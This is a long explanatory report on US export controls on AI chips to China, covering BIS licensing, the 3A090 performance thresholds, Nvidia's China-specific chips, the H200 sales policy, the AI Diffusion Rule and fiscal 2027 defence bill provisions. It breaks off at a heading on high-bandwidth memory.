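# US export controls on AI chips to China: control lists, end-use monitoring and limits on services

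## How US export controls work and what they cover

US export controls on AI chips require sellers to get a government licence before sending China advanced processors, or the machines, memory and expertise used to make them. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for training or running AI models. The US government began tightening its controls on Chinese chip technology in 2018 and extended them to AI chips as a class in October 2022. The controls fall well short of an embargo, since they still allow trade in older chip technology and many materials, as well as much joint research, and officials have licensed some capable AI chips for sale in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licence applications and pursues violations.

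### The chips and their makers

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying big tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications can run at the same time. AI chips, many of which descend from the graphics processing units (GPUs) used in video gaming, can do thousands at once, while an ordinary processor can do only a few. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained in 2024 and which later models have long overtaken, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Each H100 chip performed roughly 400 trillion operations a second, so a single one would have needed some 3,000 years. Meta used about 16,000 of them and needed a few months. Running a trained model for its users takes chips too. Export controls on AI chips are therefore largely about quantity. A Chinese laboratory with a dozen smuggled H100s can study them, but it cannot train a leading model on them.

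Few firms can supply such chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of those on the open market, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all of the most advanced ones. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Nikon and Canon in Japan make older kinds. China has firms at each of these stages, but they all trail the leaders. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, SMIC fabricates chips, and Changxin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to make HBM, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress. The United States is strong in chip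 design and several types of chipmaking equipment, but most of the chips, memory and lithography machines are made elsewhere, so controls on shipments from American ports alone would miss most of the trade.

### Licences

Under the regulations that BIS administers, an export is an item or technical data sent out of the United States. A re-export moves a controlled item from one foreign country to another, as when a dealer in Malaysia sends servers with Nvidia chips to China. A transfer between two companies within Malaysia can also need a licence. A licence permits a particular transaction, with a named recipient and a stated use.

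How hard it is to get a licence depends on the review policy that BIS attaches to the requirement. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption and weigh the buyer, the purpose and the risk of diversion, which is the movement of an item to a recipient, place or use that the authorisation does not allow. The list of controlled items alone does not show how strict the policy is at a given moment, because lenient review can allow many sales of items that require a licence. In August 2025, for example, BIS used its discretion to approve sales to China of two chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.

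BIS runs a "validated end-user" programme that lets approved companies deal in certain dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, without a licence for each transaction. AMEC, a leading Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, was on the list of approved companies until December 2024.

A company that ignores the rules risks criminal charges and fines. Cadence, an American supplier of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in July 2025 to charges over sales to China's National University of Defense Technology and paid about $213 million in penalties. The sales ran from 2015 to 2021, so the plea came about four years after they ended. Liability often depends on what the exporter knew. BIS publishes "red flags" that should prompt a seller to check a customer more closely, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the knowledge standard limits a firm's liability for what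 ultimately happens to its goods.

### Four kinds of control

The need for a licence can arise from the item, the recipient, the purpose, or the help that someone gives.

A list-based control applies to any item whose technical description appears on the Commerce Control List. The H100 is fast enough to be covered by the chip entry, so selling it to China requires a licence whether the buyer is civilian or military. Sellers like the clarity of such a rule, but they can also design products to avoid it. Nvidia has built several chips for China that were just below the limits in force at the time, and Changxin reportedly recalculated the features of its own chips for the same reason.

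End-user controls restrict exports according to who receives them. The main instrument is the Entity List, on which BIS places foreign firms and people whose activities it judges contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or likely to become so. Huawei is the best-known entry. A supplier needs a licence to send it items on the Commerce Control List and many ordinary items. This approach spares companies that give no cause for concern, but it depends on BIS knowing which companies do, and on those companies not moving their operations to unlisted firms. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government and reportedly transferred some research teams and design capability with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed licensing technology from US firms. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of September 2025, listings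 covered only parts of a firm and the subsidiaries that BIS had named. Changxin was not on the list and could buy American chipmaking equipment. BIS has also had to list intermediaries, because some Chinese firms were accused of passing controlled equipment to SMIC, which was already on the list. It added several of these firms in September 2025.

An end-use control applies when the seller knows, or has reason to know, that an item will be used for a particular purpose. A silicon-etching machine that isn't on any control list may still need a licence if it is going to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. A buyer's intended use is harder to verify than its identity. BIS used to waive licences for dual-use goods sold to Chinese military firms if the goods were for non-military work. The first Trump administration dropped that distinction and revived a list of military end users, who could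 receive specified items only under licence.

Services controls restrict the help that people and companies can provide. Since October 2022, an American engineer has needed a licence to service equipment in a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, even if all the equipment arrived legally. Renting out computing power is also a service, but it is hard to cover under laws about the movement of goods, software and technology, because a Chinese company that rents time on chips in Malaysia receives none of the chips. BIS dealt with this in November 2026 by requiring a licence for the chips that go into the data centre.

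Any of these controls can be narrow or country-wide. A country-wide control applies to every recipient in a country, named or not, so a company cannot avoid it the way Honor did. It also covers buyers with no military connection. The AI chip controls apply to Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, and to Macau. They also apply to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in those places. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing firm faces the same licence requirement as its parent, because BIS goes by where the ultimate parent is headquartered.

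### The foreign direct product rule

Suppose Huawei designs a chip and asks a Taiwanese foundry to fabricate it. Although the chip will never pass through the United States, the foreign direct product rule makes it subject to US export controls because the foundry uses American machines and software. The foundry therefore needs a licence from BIS before it can deliver the chip. BIS introduced this version of the rule in 2020, specifically for chips made for Huawei.

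In 2024 BIS widened the rule to cover more chipmaking equipment and chips, and tightened exports to 16 Chinese entities. Together with new country-wide controls on HBM, this brought South Korean memory makers with plants in China under US jurisdiction. BIS has also targeted finished products. In May 2025 it concluded that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls, and warned that anyone who used them would also violate the controls.

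The rule works because almost no advanced chip plant runs without American technology, so it would not cover a manufacturer that replaced every American component and program. Foreign governments may also resent a US agency deciding what their companies can sell. The United States has therefore negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their national controls on equipment with its own, and the MATCH Act, now before Congress, would press allies to go further.

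### What the controls are for

The official aim is to keep computing power away from Chinese military and intelligence work. The fullest recent statement of this aim is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026). According to the rule, large amounts of computing power can train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, better conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The rule uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI, as federal documents have done since an executive order of autumn 2026. In keeping with the narrow aim, the new data-centre control requires no licence for computing power used for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next product or video for a customer, because BIS sees no comparable threat in it.

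A wider aim is to keep the United States ahead in AI and chips. The Congressional Research Service attributes both aims to US policy since 2018, when officials set out to sustain the American lead and slow Chinese development of competing capabilities. The US House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the April draft of the MATCH Act, combines the two aims. It opens by stating that AI is changing "military affairs and the balance of power" and that the United States and its allies hold an advantage in the underlying technology. Three conservative groups (American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action) endorsed the wider aim in a letter to House leaders that Semafor published in August 2026. They called American and allied dominance in AI chips "a national and economic security imperative".

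The aims can justify different controls. If only military use mattered, BIS might be expected to restrict only named military buyers. The main argument for broader controls, even with that narrow aim, is China's policy of military-civil fusion, under which the state seeks to use commercial advances in chips and AI for military purposes. If the army can use a civilian data centre on request, keeping chips from the army means keeping them from the data centre too. Much of the case for country-wide controls therefore depends on how far fusion works in practice.

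People who want an American lead also disagree about how to keep it. Some hold that every advanced chip sold to China fills a gap that Chinese industry cannot yet fill itself. Others fear that the controls speed up China's search for substitutes, and want to lift them on chips so that Chinese companies keep depending on American suppliers. China's government committed to substitution before the controls, in a 2014 policy that set the goal of a world-leading semiconductor industry at every stage of the supply chain by 2030. This weakens the claim that the controls caused the drive for self-reliance, though they may have strengthened it.

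### From October 2022 to November 2026

In October 2022, BIS placed China-wide controls on certain advanced logic chips, the equipment for making them, and American help to the plants that make them. The chip controls covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then released the A800 and H800, which were legal to sell to China because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Chinese firm DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

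In October 2023, BIS rewrote the thresholds to cover those two chips. The new thresholds measure total processing performance (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation) and that performance relative to the chip's area. BIS also extended controls to Chinese firms that design chips with American software, which observers saw as an attempt to stop them from sending designs to foundries abroad. Nvidia announced the H20 for China the next month. Each such round of revisions takes BIS time, and Chinese buyers can stockpile chips if they see signs that a rule is coming.

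In December 2024, the United States imposed country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging tools, widened the foreign direct product rule, and added 140 more Chinese entities to the Entity List.

On 15 January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements for AI chips worldwide. The rule exempted a first tier made up of the United States and 18 close partners. It capped the total computing power that most other countries could import, with easier terms for approved data centres, and set a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. Its purpose was to stop Chinese firms from obtaining or using chips through third countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and BIS never enforced it.

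The US then tightened some controls and loosened others during 2025. BIS added 42 Chinese entities to the Entity List in March and 23 in September, and that autumn it announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China would lose their validated end-user status at the end of the year. It also began to require licences for the H20 and for chip-design software. It dropped the software requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms, and approved H20 exports in August on the condition that the US government receive 15% of the proceeds. Some former officials objected that the administration was trading security decisions for concessions and revenue, which earlier administrations had refused to do. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reports that by December the administration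 was moving to license Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip.

The November 2026 rule tightened controls again, mostly outside China. It requires licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, and for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt in those five countries if they report to BIS. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, but addresses the same concern about third countries with narrower controls.

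### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

BIS can loosen most of these controls as easily as it tightened them. Members of Congress have tried to limit that freedom by writing controls into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In 2025, lawmakers left out of the bill the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their AI chips to American customers before selling them to China. Bloomberg Law described this as a victory for Nvidia in *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

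Three bills took its place. The AI Overwatch Act, which Representative Brian Mast introduced in December 2025, would give Congress a say over exports of advanced chips to adversaries. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track their chips, and the MATCH Act deals with allies' exports of chipmaking equipment. In July 2026 the House passed its first version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) quoted sources that month who expected the Senate's version to include all three chip acts, which the White House opposed.

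Reports in early December disagreed on whether all three measures had survived. On 4 December, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chairman whose consent was the last one needed, had agreed to attach them. On the morning of 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported a warning from Senator Ruben Gallego that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait. The House released its draft, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (US House of Representatives, 2026), after that warning, with a time stamp of 5:30 that afternoon. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) of Reuters, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, found all three measures in it.

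The bill includes a softened version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that it would still ban the use of US technology in exports to China of several critical tools that current rules permit. He said the bill would also prohibit sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. BIS would have no discretion over Blackwell during those 18 months. The ban would not cover the H200, which is one generation older and which the United States still allowed into China case by case in early December.

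The House could vote within the week. But on 9 December, *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reported that the House and Senate had failed to reach a compromise and had introduced different versions of the bill. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president, and until then the three chip acts remain proposals.

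## The chip list: performance thresholds and where they apply

An AI chip needs an export licence if its performance puts it inside entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List. The entry sets numerical limits instead of naming products, and these limits apply equally to Nvidia's graphics processors, Google's tensor processing units and chips designed for a single task. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the entry's full text, including the formulas exporters must use.

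### How to score a chip

The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same score in either format. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits.

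The exporter has to use the chip's theoretical peak speed, in whichever number format gives the highest score. If the chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds their scores together. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed that results, but BIS counts only the speed without skipping.

The entry also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind found in advanced chips, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon from an older process.

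Density matters because buyers can combine small chips. Take a chip with a TPP of 2,000 on a die of 300 square millimetres. It is slow for an AI chip, but four of them in one server have a combined TPP of 8,000. Its density of 6.7 puts it under control despite its modest speed. A chip falls within the entry if it meets any row of this table:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
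| a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as most gaming cards, are exempt from paragraphs a and b if their TPP is below 4,800. Faster gaming cards, and data-centre chips in paragraph b, may qualify for an exception that lets the seller notify BIS instead of applying for a licence. The summary of the November 2026 rule lists changes to where the entry applies and to the duties of chip factories, but none to these thresholds.

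### From the A100 to the H20

The original entry of October 2022 had two tests, and a chip needed a licence only if it met both. One was a processing score of 4,800, calculated in much the same way as TPP. The other was a data rate of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) between the chip and others like it. Link speed matters because a large training run is divided among thousands of chips that keep exchanging results. Nvidia's published specifications give the following scores:

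| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | 2022 thresholds | 2023 thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not yet on sale | Not covered |

The A100 only just met both thresholds. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 312 times 16 is 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. For the Chinese market, Nvidia lowered the link speed of the A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed, at more than three times the 2022 limit, but needed no licence because its link speed was below the threshold.

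Slower links delay a training run, but engineers can recover some of the lost time by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. According to Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, BIS concluded that the modified chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on H800s, and the model was so much better than analysts had expected from a Chinese company that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% in a day.

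BIS dropped the link test in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published in the Federal Register, replaced the old parameters with the simpler paragraphs a and b. The A800 and H800 then needed licences because of their total processing performance (TPP) alone.

Nvidia then built the H20 to fit under the new limits. It used the large H100 die, about 814 square millimetres, with fewer working cores. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, for a TPP of 2,368, which is 32 below the threshold in paragraph b.1. Paragraph b.2 sets a lower TPP threshold of 1,600 but covers only chips with a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. The unused silicon helped keep the density that low. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same chip would have needed a licence.

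The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so it is a poor chip for training large models. Running a model depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to read much of the model from memory to produce each new word and often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 can read about 4,000 GB/s from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the standard H100. The thresholds in paragraphs a and b do not include memory speed, so in 2023 Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the chip it replaced.

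### Why the list covers every buyer in China

In its 2022 controls, BIS required licences for sales to anyone in China, rather than only to known suppliers of the Chinese military. According to Allen and Goldston, the package that included this requirement reversed nearly 30 years of trade policy.

One reason for country-wide controls is that a military institute on the Entity List can buy chips through a company that is not on it. Setting up a shell company is quick, while BIS needs evidence before it can list one. In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, studied Chinese military purchasing records and found that most of the advanced chips in them were American designs. The military was therefore getting these chips even though end-user controls had been in force for years. The study covers only purchases in public records. It also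 describes the market before the country-wide controls, so it is better evidence for introducing them than for how well they have worked.

Even an honest civilian buyer may end up serving China's military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites military-civil fusion as a reason for the controls, and the Congressional Research Service says that Chinese industrial policy obscures which companies and activities are military. A seller who checks a customer carefully may find nothing wrong because the military use has not yet begun.

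Applying the controls to all of China is even easier to defend if the aim is to keep an American lead. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said of China in December 2023, "No way are we going to let them catch up." Chips in commercial laboratories matter as much for that aim as chips in military ones, and arguably more, because commercial laboratories build China's best models.

Applying the controls to all of China does not stop buyers from using shell companies, however. A buyer who can no longer use one in Shenzhen can try one in Kuala Lumpur, and much of BIS's work since 2022 has been an attempt to follow such purchases abroad.

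### Objections to performance thresholds

Critics say that any published threshold invites companies to design chips just below it, as Nvidia did with the H800 and H20 and is still doing. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules. The list price of the order was over $35 billion. If each card had a TPP of 2,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the order would have as much raw computing power as 380,000 H100s, but it would be harder to use for training because the work would be spread over many more devices.

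Defenders of thresholds reply that a company that designs chips below the threshold is obeying the rule, and that what matters is how much performance it has to give up. In 2022 BIS put the threshold in the wrong place, and Nvidia complied by reducing link speed without reducing arithmetic performance. In 2023 it had to cut arithmetic performance by 85%. This argument is good for training but weaker for running models, where memory speed matters more. Large orders of weak chips also undermine it, since neither TPP nor density limits how many a buyer can have.

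Performance thresholds also become outdated, as they did in earlier US export controls on ordinary computers. In 2004 the Defense and Energy departments reviewed the speed measure then in use, and the agencies concerned concluded that it had not kept up with computer design. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula gave systems built from cheap, widely available processors the same rating as specialised high-end machines. BIS switched to a new formula. The same problem is starting to appear with AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, which is higher than that of the A100, a chip the controls were written to stop.

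Whether a fixed threshold should rise with technology depends on the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to prevent dangerous uses, such as designing a weapon, a chip that was dangerous in 2022 is still dangerous, and better algorithms may have made it more so. If the purpose is to preserve a lead, the limit can rise as American chips improve. Keeping it fixed would widen the gap between the chips China can buy and the best American ones. The A100 scored barely above 4,800, while Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, took the second view in a January 2026 BIS statement defending sales of the H200. He said that controls "should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under conditions would strengthen the American technology industry.

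The third complaint is that country-wide thresholds apply to hospitals, universities and online shops. BIS has accommodated some of them by exempting most gaming cards and recommender systems, and others may still get licences. But with a general exemption for civilian buyers, BIS would again have to work out who was really civilian, which is the problem country-wide scope was meant to solve.

### The H20 ban and its reversal

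In April 2025, BIS told Nvidia directly that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China, without changing any thresholds. Notifying a company this way is much quicker than rewriting the list, but the notice binds only the company that receives it and does not appear in the published entry for other sellers to read.

The administration reversed its position that summer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played down the H20 in July, calling it Nvidia's "4th best" chip. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles to the government's 15% share of the proceeds. The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the law that governs export controls bars BIS from charging fees for considering or issuing a licence.

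US permission was no longer enough for Nvidia to sell its chips in China, because Beijing also objected to them. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over the H20's security, and in August officials urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. In September the regulator effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

### Selling the H200

On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. This was a far larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, 15,832, but its memory is faster.

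BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case, rather than presuming denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, falls just under both limits. The B200 is well above them. BIS has begun to consider memory bandwidth, but only to decide which chips qualify for easier review.

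The exporter has to certify a long list of conditions:

- **Volume.** The total TPP of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers for use in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had supplied a million H200s at home, it could send up to 500,000 to China.
- **American supply.** Sales to China may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
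- **Testing.** An independent laboratory, with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal, must check samples from every shipment on American soil.
- **Users.** The buyer may not be a military or intelligence user, or give one remote access. The exporter must tell BIS about any remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, and describe how the buyer screens customers and protects the site.

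A laboratory can verify a chip's speed before export, but checking whether users meet the conditions depends largely on what the buyer tells the exporter. The volume cap applies to each product separately and rises with American sales, so it does not limit China's total computing power.

The testing condition also lets the government collect a tariff on chips bound for China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a direct shipment from there to China would still face a presumption of denial. The chips must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the government introduced the tariff alongside the revised policy and tied it to the same performance thresholds. Taxing the chips as imports may avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes, though a court could consider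 the purpose of routing them through the United States as well as the form of the tax.

### How many H200s reached China

By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Kessler said in mid-July that chip deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* that these deliveries made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July.

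Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October and then stopped. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China (quoted in AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). She did not say why, or whether shipments would resume. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) also reported the halt and noted that Nvidia had left such sales out of its forecast.

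The main obstacle seems to have been the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to rely less on American technology. In July, officials told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for running them. In early November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them.

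The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, which is probably too low, that many chips would cost $12 billion, while Nvidia's reported sales of licensed chips to China over the two quarters were less than $3.3 billion. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stockpile as sales, or the anonymous sources overstated it. The deliveries that Reuters could describe amount to tens of thousands of chips, plus small quantities through intermediaries. That is enough to train a serious model, but a small part of what the American licences would have allowed.

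Chinese companies still wanted American chips in 2026, even though sales were low. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. The low sales are also poor evidence that the American list worked, since by then Washington was willing to license the H200 and Beijing was restricting it.

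### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act is the main attempt in Congress to stop the executive branch from making such concessions alone. As Representative Mast introduced it, the bill would give the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees 30 days to review, and possibly block, licences for advanced chips bound for China and other adversaries, much as Congress already reviews large arms sales. Senator Jim Banks, who leads the Senate effort, got the measure into that chamber's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

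By December attention had moved to the proposed 18-month ban on Blackwell sales, which would cover other countries of concern as well as China, according to Faisal. Chips like the B200 are already far above the January ceiling and face a presumption of denial, so the ban would change little at first. But it would stop a president from allowing Blackwell sales the way Trump allowed H200 sales.

A ban in statute, however, can become outdated as technology advances, just as BIS's rules can, and Congress would be slow to update it. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the package's sudden momentum to bipartisan criticism of Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and to questions about whether the company's leadership had complied with export law.

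### Chinese companies outside China

As Chinese technology companies lost access to Nvidia's best chips at home, they turned to data centres in Southeast Asia. BIS had partly anticipated this in October 2023, when it extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

BIS repeated the point in guidance on 31 May 2026. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the supply chain, but trade lawyers cited in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) said the document mostly clarified an existing rule. The clarification still had some value because companies had been unsure which related provisions still applied after BIS announced in 2025 that it would abandon the AI Diffusion Rule.

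The headquarters rule now, oddly, makes it harder for Alibaba to get H200s for its subsidiary in Singapore than for a data centre in Hangzhou. BIS will consider an application for the Hangzhou data centre case by case, but it starts from a presumption of denial for the Singapore subsidiary, because the January concession covers only users located in China or Macau.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A headquarters test works only if the seller knows who the buyer really is. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made the controls less dependent on that knowledge by requiring a licence worldwide for the chips in paragraph a, with an exemption for small orders.

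The rule measured its national caps in TPP. Each middle-tier country had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. The rule also introduced the first controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. These controls applied to closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

The argument for a worldwide system was that smugglers and front companies can move between countries, and a cap on each country limits the damage even if officials miss them. But the middle tier included close partners such as Poland and Switzerland, which disliked the caps. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes protests from both industry and partner governments. Countries that could not get enough American chips might also have turned to Chinese suppliers, although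 those had few to spare in 2025.

The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the printed regulations until November 2026, when BIS removed it along with the controls on model weights. Two parts remain: an exception for companies that need controlled chips for manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### Five more countries

Now that the worldwide requirement is gone, the chip list again applies to three groups of countries. Group D:5 contains countries under arms embargoes, D:1 contains those that raise national security concerns, and D:4, which includes several Gulf states, contains those that raise concerns about missile technology. Some close partners are exempt even if they are in one of these groups. BIS has also extended the list's coverage to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

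The new requirement took effect on 19 November 2026. It applies to shipments into the five countries and to transfers within them, so a Malaysian dealer may need a licence to pass a server to another Malaysian company. Under the exemption for buyers with American parent companies, an American cloud company only has to file paperwork to keep supplying its data centre in Johor, while a local competitor has to wait for a licence. BIS may consider the American company less risky, but the exemption also gives that company a commercial advantage that the five governments are likely to notice.

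Limiting the list to five countries spares Poland and Switzerland, but buyers can try to route chips through a country that isn't on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security has prepared for this in two ways. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser, and a government that tolerates evasion may face import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower standing in the US export control system. Both measures depend on officials detecting the new route, and some chips will already have gone through by then.

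## Controls on memory, chipmaking equipment and foundries

A ban on selling finished AI chips to China achieves little if Chinese companies can make equivalent chips at home or have a foreign factory make them. BIS therefore also controls chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January 2025 it added new duties for foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to check what they are making. Huawei has benefited from gaps in all three areas.

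### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch away the exposed material, deposit thin films of metal or insulator, and clean and inspect the result. The factory repeats this cycle for each layer. A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Labels such as 7 and 5 nanometres name generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and do not measure any particular part of the chip.

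Lithography is the stage where foreign supply is hardest to replace. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, generated by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts and costs between $150 million and $400 million. The Dutch government has kept ASML, the only company that makes them, from selling them to China since 2019. China is closer to making its own etching and deposition machines. American and Japanese firms lead that market, but Chinese toolmakers such as AMEC and Naura compete in it. Industry sources quoted in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a December 2024 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, saw Chinese firms advancing faster in etching and deposition than in lithography.

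The memory for AI chips is made in separate factories from the processors. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a manufacturer etches vertical holes through memory chips, fills them with metal to form connections called through-silicon vias, and stacks the chips so that signals can travel vertically between them. A packaging plant then mounts several stacks beside the processor on a shared base. TSMC's version of this packaging process is the standard for advanced AI chips.

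### High-bandwidth memory

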